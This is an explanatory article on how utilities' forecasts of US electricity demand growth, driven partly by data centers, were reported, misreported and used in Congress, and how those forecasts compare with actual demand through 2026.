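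According to Broadband Breakfast's *Lawmakers Look To Boost Electricity Grid Ahead of AI Surge*, Representative Duncan, who chaired a House energy subcommittee, cited estimates that demand may grow by 5% each year and by up to 20% in some areas. The report has similar numbers, 4.7% for the country and more than 20% for Arizona Public Service, but both cover five years. The article doesn't name the source of Duncan's estimates, so any connection to the report is a guess.

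Utilities had nearly doubled their projections of growth in demand, but Halper wrote that they had nearly doubled their projections of "the amount of power they will need." The projected amount had risen by only 2.1%. He made the same mistake about Georgia, writing that projected electricity *use* was 17 times its earlier level. If that were true, Georgia Power's peak of about 16 GW would become roughly 270 GW, almost a third of the national total. The Times correctly described a sixteenfold increase in expected *growth*.

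Pinpoint Policy Institute's *Power Hungry* (2024) simplified further with the headline "Electricity Demand Doubles in One Year". The text below it describes a doubled projection of growth, but the institute then confused the 38 GW of projected growth with the revision to the forecast. It equated the revision with the demand of almost four New York Cities, at 5 GW each, and later gave four New York Cities as the growth over five years, although 38 GW would equal nearly eight. *Power Hungry* concluded that the country would probably need more fossil-fuel generation.

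Ivanova mistakenly wrote that demand would grow by 0.9% a year while "the capacity added to the grid" would increase by only 0.5%. Both numbers are forecasts of demand growth; 0.9% is the new one and 0.5% is the old one. Her version implies a shortage of supply, which Wilson and Zimmerman never calculated.

Gramlich made errors of his own in the RealClearWire op-ed he wrote with Hassenboehler. They put the planned investment in data centers at $150 million instead of $150 billion, and wrote that Arizona's forecast had "just doubled". Arizona Public Service had raised its forecast for 2028 by 11%, although the growth within that forecast had roughly doubled, from about 0.9 GW to 1.8 GW.

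### Was there a crisis?

The energy lawyer Steve Huntoon attacked the Post's article in *Counterflow*, his column for RTO Insider. He argued that Halper had ignored the organizations that know most about the grid, and he used NERC's data to dispute both halves of the Post's headline. NERC expected peak demand to grow by only 1.0% a year in summer and 1.2% in winter over the next ten years, well below the rates in its charts for 1995 to 2014. Developers were also planning about 370 GW of new generation by 2033, compared with about 1,300 GW already in operation. Huntoon accepted that they would not build all of it, and that wind and solar are less dependable than plants that can run on demand, but he saw challenges rather than a crisis.

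Huntoon does not mention Grid Strategies, and his growth rates hardly conflict with its findings. Wilson and Zimmerman reported growth of 0.93% a year, slightly less than his summer figure. They described it as part of a return to historic growth rates and cited outside forecasts of about 1.5%. They claimed that growth had resumed after a long pause, and NERC's figures support that. But given Huntoon's numbers, some of their language, such as "shocking", seems too strong for the country as a whole.

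His historical comparison is weaker than it looks because the NERC chart shows the growth planners forecast each year, and actual consumption grew by less than 1% a year in the 2000s. The high forecasts from that period therefore don't prove that the grid recently coped with faster growth. They do suggest that planners can overestimate demand for years at a time, which is also a problem for the 2023 forecasts.

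Huntoon's point about supply is stronger. Growth of 1% a year would add about 85 GW to the national peak in ten years, less than a quarter of the planned 370 GW. Wilson and Zimmerman agreed that there were plenty of projects, so the disagreement is about how many would open in time and how many old plants would close. In PJM, utilities were preparing to retire about 40 GW this decade. PJM had approved 40 GW of new capacity, mostly wind, solar and batteries, but local opposition and equipment shortages had stalled many of those projects, according to the Times.

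A national average can also hide local shortages. For Georgia, Huntoon answered this by listing steps Georgia Power planned to take, including buying power from Mississippi and Florida, adding batteries and building gas turbines. His answer is a fair reply to the claim that America was running out of power, and it also shows why Wilson and Zimmerman wanted more links between regions. Huntoon also called for high-voltage connections between Texas and the rest of the country.

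### Congress, regulators and experts

CSIS held an event on the subject on February 28, 2024, a week before the Post's article. Weeks (2024), covering the event for S&P Global, wrote that the report had shown that demand was increasing, although it had shown only that forecasts of demand were increasing. Gramlich told the audience that nobody knew whether demand would grow by 1% or 5% a year, and that every utility needed to start working it out.

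McGeady argued that building too little would be riskier than building too much. Brian Janous, Microsoft's former head of energy, said that utilities have no incentive to build ahead of demand. In CSIS's follow-up article, McGeady called demand growth an issue of national strategic importance because a power shortage could hold back semiconductor manufacturing and AI. He also repeated the transmission argument, writing that large, planned expansions give customers better value than piecemeal local projects.

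Utilities cited the report in Congress. At a Senate hearing on May 21, Fowke used it to support his point that construction of new transmission lines had fallen from 1,700 to 645 miles a year. He supported interregional transmission, but his first request was for Congress to prevent "premature retirements" of power plants that can run on demand. AI was also much more prominent in his testimony than in the report. He presented a forecast that AI's electricity use would grow from 8 TWh in 2024 to 652 TWh by the early 2030s. That 652 TWh is about nine times what BCG's higher case implied for generative AI in 2030.

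Two other witnesses made related arguments without citing Grid Strategies. Mills (2024), in *Testimony of Mark P. Mills*, declared that the era of slow to flat load growth was over and concluded that the country could no longer consider an "energy transition" away from conventional power. Onaran (2024), in *Written Testimony of Karen Onaran*, asked for stronger interregional planning on behalf of large industrial customers and took her demand forecast from the consultancy Brattle.

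The clearest use of the report's headline figures in Congress came at a House hearing on AI and energy on June 4. Dion (2024), speaking for EEI in *Testimony of Phil Dion*, cited the report's finding that forecast growth in power demand had risen from 2.6% to 4.7%, with ten planning areas accounting for most of the rise. He conceded that it was uncertain how accurate the forecasts were but considered the trend clear, and he asked mainly for faster permits and less litigation over new infrastructure.

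The Missouri Public Service Commission has on file a copy of Brattle's *Electricity Demand Growth and Forecasting in a Time of Change*, which cites Wilson and Zimmerman's report in a footnote. The citation shows that other consultants used the report, but not that the commission relied on it.

FERC issued Order No. 1920, a major rule on long-term transmission planning, in May 2024. In its announcement, FERC described an "unprecedented surge in demand", much as Grid Strategies had. But the rulemaking was well under way before the report came out. ACORE, a renewable energy group, had commented on the proposed rule sixteen months earlier, in August 2022, according to its *FERC Issues Final Regional Transmission Planning and Cost Allocation Rule*. Whether the order cites the report is unconfirmed, and similar language is not evidence of influence. The order also deals with planning *within* regions.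 Fowke told senators that a lasting framework for lines *between* regions, which Wilson and Zimmerman had wanted most, would require action by Congress.

Gramlich made the case to the Senate energy committee himself on July 23, 2025, using a newer and much higher forecast from his firm. He acknowledged that utilities' forecasts might be overstated, and he considered the power supply adequate for reliability in the short and medium term, a view closer to Huntoon's position than to the Post's headline. He still recommended transmission, but now mainly to hold down electricity bills. He said well-planned, high-capacity lines could save households $6.3 billion to $10.4 billion a year after paying for the lines, an estimate from a Grid Strategies study.

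## What has happened to the forecasts and to demand since 2023?

Utilities and grid operators have raised their forecasts much faster than demand has grown. Their 2023 filings forecast 38 GW of growth over five years, and by 2025 their five-year forecast was more than four times that. Demand has been growing by roughly 2% to 3% a year, faster than they expected in 2023 but about half the rate they now forecast through 2030.

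### From 38 GW to 166 GW

In the December 2024 edition, Wilson and colleagues counted 66 GW of growth through 2029 in that year's filings and added about 61 GW from newer forecasts that planning areas had not yet filed, for a total of 128 GW after rounding. In November 2025 they reported 166 GW of growth, which would raise the summer peak by 20%, from 829 GW in 2025 to 995 GW in 2030. Six regions accounted for over 80% of the growth, and ERCOT alone for almost a third. The 2025 edition was still the latest on Grid Strategies' list at the end of August 2026. The firm has released each edition in November or December.

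These totals aren't fully comparable with the 38 GW, which came from filings alone.

| Edition | Growth in the filings | With unfiled updates |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 38 GW | about 45 GW |
| 2024 | 66 GW | 128 GW |
| 2025 | about 150 GW | 166 GW |

The 45 GW includes the increases that three utilities had announced by December 2023. The 150 GW leaves out the one update in the 2025 edition, nearly 16 GW for SPP. Growth in the filings rose by about 74% in a year, although comparing 38 GW with 128 GW would suggest that the forecast more than tripled. Growth in the filings more than doubled the following year, largely because ERCOT and others filed load that Grid Strategies had already counted as updates. With updates included, growth rose 30% that year.

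Some of the 2024 updates were educated guesses. Georgia Power had reported almost 15 GW more load from potential large customers for 2029, and it appeared to count about half of such load in its forecast, so Wilson and colleagues added 7.3 GW.

The largest update, 36.9 GW for ERCOT, came after a new Texas law required the grid operator to consider projects without a signed contract if an officer of the local transmission company vouched for them in a letter. ERCOT chose to count half of that load. In its 2025 filing, ERCOT raised its forecast again, to 138.9 GW in 2030, even after cutting 62 GW from the transmission companies' numbers. Between the 2024 and 2025 filings, planners raised the national forecast for 2030 by 87 GW. More than half of that increase, 49 GW, came from ERCOT, which had just changed which projects it counts.

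### How much has demand grown?

Peak electricity demand across the 48 contiguous states, meaning the highest in any single hour, rose by 1.9% between 2024 and 2025, according to *U.S. electricity peak demand set new records twice in July* from the Energy Information Administration (EIA), the federal energy statistics agency. The table also gives total generation, from EIA's *Short-Term Energy Outlook* (2026), and peaks for the two largest hotspots of 2023.

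| Measure | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peak, 48 states | 745 GW | 759 GW | unconfirmed | |
| US generation | 4,309 TWh | 4,425 TWh | 4,539 TWh (estimate) | 4,595 TWh (forecast) |
| PJM metered summer peak | 152.6 GW | 160.2 GW | 162.2 GW (by mid-July) | |
| ERCOT peak | below 85.5 GW | below 85.5 GW | at least 91.1 GW | |

Generation is somewhat higher than consumption, partly because power lines lose some energy. Generation grew by 2.7% in 2025, and EIA estimates that it will grow by about 2.6% in 2026, partly because of a hot summer. EIA forecasts growth of only 1.2% in 2027 because it assumes milder weather.

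EIA's July figures, reported in Reuters' *US power use to beat record highs in 2026 and 2027* (2026), imply that US electricity consumption would grow by 3.0% in 2027. By October the agency had cut its forecast for that year to 1.6%, according to Enerdata's *US electricity consumption is expected to rise by 2%/year* (2026). A small part of the cut came from Texas, where Governor Greg Abbott announced on August 3 a pause on new data center development, according to Oil & Gas Watch's *AI demand expected to drive U.S. power use to record highs* (2026).

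The 759 GW peak is not directly comparable with the planners' 829 GW for the same year, so the 70 GW difference does not measure how far they overshot. Their total is a sum of peaks that fall at different times. In 2026, for example, PJM set its record on July 2 and ERCOT on July 22. Planners also generally forecast for typical weather, while a measured peak usually comes on an unusually hot day. Growth rates are easier to compare than levels, but a single year's rate can still depend mostly on the heat.

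The planners' own estimates of current demand avoid both problems. In 2023 they started from about 814 GW and expected growth of 0.93% a year, which implies 829 GW in 2025. In their 2025 filings, they estimated that year's peak at the same 829 GW, so after two years peak demand was about where the 2023 forecast implied it would be. Grid Strategies calls the 25 GW rise from 2022 to 2025 "actual" growth, but the 829 GW is itself a forecast for that summer. Between 2022 and 2025, planners raised their forecast for 2025 by 7 GW and their forecast for 2030 by 149 GW, so almost all of the new growth is forecast for after 2025.

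Energy use is a harsher test of the newer forecasts. Planners expected it to grow by 5.7% a year from 2025 to 2030. If it grows at the rates EIA gives for generation in 2026 and 2027, it will then have to grow by more than 8% a year to reach the level planners forecast for 2030, about as fast as in the 1950s. The 2023 filings' forecast of 4,604 TWh in 2030 now looks too low by the same test, because energy use would reach that level by growing less than 1% a year after 2027.

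### The hotspots of 2023

Planners have since raised their forecasts for 2030 by very different amounts:

| Planning area | Filed in 2023 | Filed in 2024 | Filed in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERCOT | 90.3 GW | 90.3 GW | 138.9 GW |
| PJM | 157.9 GW | 167.9 GW | 183.9 GW |
| MISO | 133.5 GW | 139.2 GW | 145.5 GW |
| SPP | 60.6 GW | 63.7 GW | 66.3 GW |
| CAISO | 51.3 GW | 49.7 GW | 52.9 GW |
| Duke Energy (Carolinas) | 36.8 GW | 37.8 GW | 37.5 GW |
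| Georgia Power | 17.4 GW | 23.3 GW | 25.8 GW |
| National total | 866.5 GW | 892.7 GW | 979.5 GW |

Demand on the Texas grid run by ERCOT reached a record 91.1 GW on July 22, 2026, according to EIA's *Hourly peak load in ERCOT set a new record* (2026). ERCOT's 2023 filing had forecast 89.1 GW for 2028, so demand passed that level two years early. The previous record, set in August 2023, was not broken in 2024 or 2025, so the forecast could reasonably have seemed too high in 2025.

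ERCOT's *Monthly Operational Overview July 2026* (2026) reports that the month's peak demand was 9.4 GW higher than in July 2025. New data centers would account for about a fifth of that increase, based on a July blog post in which S&P Global (2026) projected that data center demand in ERCOT would rise from about 2.2 GW in 2025 to 4 GW in 2026. Heat probably explains much of the rest. On the day of record demand, the temperature across the region averaged 91.5°F, almost six degrees above normal, according to a news story by S&P Global (2026). But a day in July 2022 was even hotter and had lower demand, so heat doesn't explain all of the growth. Demand also stayed high for longer periods, averaging a record 74.5 GW over a week in late August, according to EIA's *Weekly average load in ERCOT continues near record high* (2026).

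In 2023, PJM filed a peak demand forecast of 156.9 GW for 2029. Its metered peak had already passed that in 2025, at 160.2 GW (Energy GPS, *PJM's Summer Search*, 2026). On July 2, 2026, metered load reached 162.7 GW, and PJM put the "unrestricted" peak at a record 168.2 GW (Baker, *Hot Weather Operations and Load Management Events, July 2-3*, 2026). The unrestricted figure adds back the power customers would have used had they not cut demand under PJM's programs.

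It was 102°F in Baltimore that day. ReliabilityFirst, which oversees grid reliability in much of PJM's territory, notes that demand came within 1 GW of PJM's extreme-weather forecast, a level PJM expects demand to have a one-in-ten chance of exceeding. The 2023 forecast assumed ordinary weather, so this record doesn't prove that the forecast was too low. The new peak was also only 1.6% higher than the previous record, set in August 2006.

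*Why a Calmer Summer Outlook Hasn't Settled the Capacity Question* (Larson, 2026) reports that NERC had rated no region at high risk before the summer. PJM served the record load, but it needed federal emergency orders and customers' cuts in electricity use to do so.

Georgia Power's 2025 filing implies a peak of about 17.8 GW that year, above the 17.4 GW that the utility forecast in 2023 for 2030. Arizona Public Service, by contrast, lowered its forecast of energy use in 2030 from 50.7 TWh to 47.9 TWh. Both comparisons use the utilities' own estimates, so they are weaker evidence than the metered peaks in Texas and PJM.

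MISO's forecast hardly changed in 2023, when Wilson and Zimmerman suspected that it left out new load. The forecast has since risen by 12 GW. By contrast, TVA announced that growth could reach 1 GW a year but then filed a forecast with less growth than before.

### Which causes grew and which faded

In 2025 Wilson and colleagues attributed about 90 GW of the 166 GW, or 55%, to data centers. Market studies from 2023 had implied that data centers would account for at most a quarter to a third of the growth. Planners now publish more about the reasons for their forecasts, and Grid Strategies found or inferred a breakdown for areas with about 90% of national load. But no public utility forecast tracks AI separately, so AI's share of the 90 GW is unknown.

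EIA's consumption data also suggest that data centers are contributing to the growth in demand. Commercial customers, which include data centers, shops and offices, used 2.9% more electricity in 2025, according to Enerdata, while industrial customers used 0.7% more. EIA expects growth in industrial use to rise to 2.7% in 2027.

The forecasts still include about 30 GW for factories, but investment in battery and electric vehicle plants peaked in late 2024. Even before that, many of the new plants seemed to need too little power to affect a regional forecast. MISO reported less than 1 GW of new manufacturing load in 2024, although Michigan, Indiana and Illinois had attracted many of the projects.

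Forecast load from hydrogen production has grown much more than actual capacity. ERCOT's 2025 forecast included 8 GW of new hydrogen load by 2030, about half of all the industrial growth it forecast for Texas. In May 2024, the whole country had 116 MW of plants that make hydrogen from water, with 657 MW under construction and another 3.8 GW announced or planned. All these known projects total about 4.6 GW, less than ERCOT's forecast. The federal incentives behind them have also become less certain, and ERCOT's 8 GW is probably the easiest part of the national total to doubt.

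Oil and gas production, which Wilson and Zimmerman did not treat as a main cause in 2023, now accounts for much of the growth in SPP (5 GW) and some of it in ERCOT (3 GW). Electrification still matters most in California, where it makes up about two-thirds of the expected growth.

### Do utilities forecast too much?

Developers ask for far more power than they are likely to use. By late 2024 Oncor, the utility that serves the Dallas area, had received requests for 103 GW of new load, more than the record peak demand on the whole ERCOT grid. Some developers ask several utilities to serve the same project, and others never find a tenant or financing. In 2024 the consultancy Wood Mackenzie found 93 GW of announced data center demand at just a few utilities, but thought 23 GW was a realistic five-year total for the whole country.

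Utilities also have a reason to overestimate demand, since a power shortage is worse for them than a surplus. Wilson and colleagues wrote in 2024 that Georgia Power had designed its large-load forecast to have a 95% probability of being too high. A high forecast protects reliability, but customers may pay for unneeded plants and lines.

Real projects may still open late. The consultancy Ascend Analytics found that over 80% of the new large loads seeking a connection in ERCOT will lack matching generation by 2030, according to Wilden's *Texas hits new peak demand record, but supply constraints will limit growth* (2026). One reason is a shortage of gas turbines. Utility Dive's *Data Centers and the US Grid* lists an article on NERC's view that connection delays complicate demand forecasting.

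Another warning sign is that planners' energy-use figures and peak forecasts together imply a load factor of 96% for new demand, compared with 82% for Dominion's large data centers. Growth outside peak hours explains part of the difference, but Wilson and colleagues suspected that some planners had assumed unrealistic load factors, as high as 100%, for large loads.

Grid Strategies estimated in 2025 that utilities had overstated data center growth by about 25 GW. It compared the 90 GW that utilities had forecast with two main benchmarks. The investment bank TD Cowen had projected 65 GW of new demand by 2030 from expected chip shipments, and a database from the firm Cleanview listed about 60 GW of data centers due to open by 2029. Neither benchmark is precise. TD Cowen's projection was already 18 months old. Cleanview may have missed some projects, but Grid Strategies counted the listed ones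 at full capacity, which new data centers take years to reach.

The correction lowers the national total from 166 GW to 141 GW, still nearly six times the 24 GW in the 2022 filings. Without data centers, the forecast would still include about 76 GW of growth, twice the 2023 total. So exaggerated data center plans alone can't explain the change since 2022. The weakness of this argument is that the remaining 76 GW is also a forecast, and it includes the Texas hydrogen plants.

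Some later forecasts are higher than Grid Strategies' benchmarks. In July 2026 the research firm BloombergNEF used a model based on chips to project US data center demand of about 118 GW in 2030 and 207 GW in 2033, according to Walton (2026), in *BNEF chip-based model pegs US data center demand at 207 GW*. These totals include existing demand, which must be subtracted to compare them with the 90 GW of growth that utilities forecast. BCG had put existing demand at 17 GW a few years earlier, and it has grown since, so the 2030 total implies growth of somewhat less than 100 GW, close to the utilities' forecast.

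Companies' chip purchases show how much computing they want to run, but the chips also need power. S&P Global expected data centers in Texas to draw perhaps 8 GW by 2030, while the load ERCOT identified in 2024 included 28 GW of *new* data centers and crypto mines by 2029. The utilities' totals for 2030 look too high given the shortage of generation and the slow growth in energy use so far, though demand could still reach them a few years later.

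### Changes in forecasting

Planners have good statistical methods for forecasting demand from homes and small businesses, but little historical data for gigawatt data centers. *Forecasting for Large Loads* (Wilson and Meyer, 2025) presented nine findings on current practice and recommended ways to measure and reduce the uncertainty in these forecasts. The Energy Systems Integration Group, a nonprofit for grid engineers, published the study. The study's 16-member editing committee included people from utilities, research laboratories and regional planning authorities, according to a presentation by Wilson (2026).

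According to the 2025 edition of the load report, such a forecast needs to estimate whether and when a project will open, how much of the requested power it will eventually use and how quickly it will reach that level. Suppose a developer asks for 500 MW. If the project has a 60% chance of opening and would use 70% of the request, a planner should count 210 MW. If it would be halfway to full load by 2030, the figure for that year is 105 MW. PacifiCorp, which serves several western states, now leaves new data centers out of its forecast because it expects them to supply their own power.

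PJM vetted large-load requests more strictly for its January 2026 forecast. The requests it was reviewing in late 2025 could have added as much as 27 GW to its forecast for 2030, almost doubling the growth it had filed. PJM's *Load Forecast Report* (2026) says PJM staff produced the January forecast independently. In September 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill on demand forecasting.

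Utilities are also making large customers pay for much of the capacity they reserve, even if they don't use it. Indiana Michigan Power requires its largest new customers to sign contracts of at least 12 years and pay for at least 80% of their reserved capacity. AEP Ohio has a similar rule for data centers, with a minimum of up to 85%. These rules mainly protect other customers from paying for unused equipment, but they should also improve forecasts by discouraging developers from reserving power for the same project in several states.
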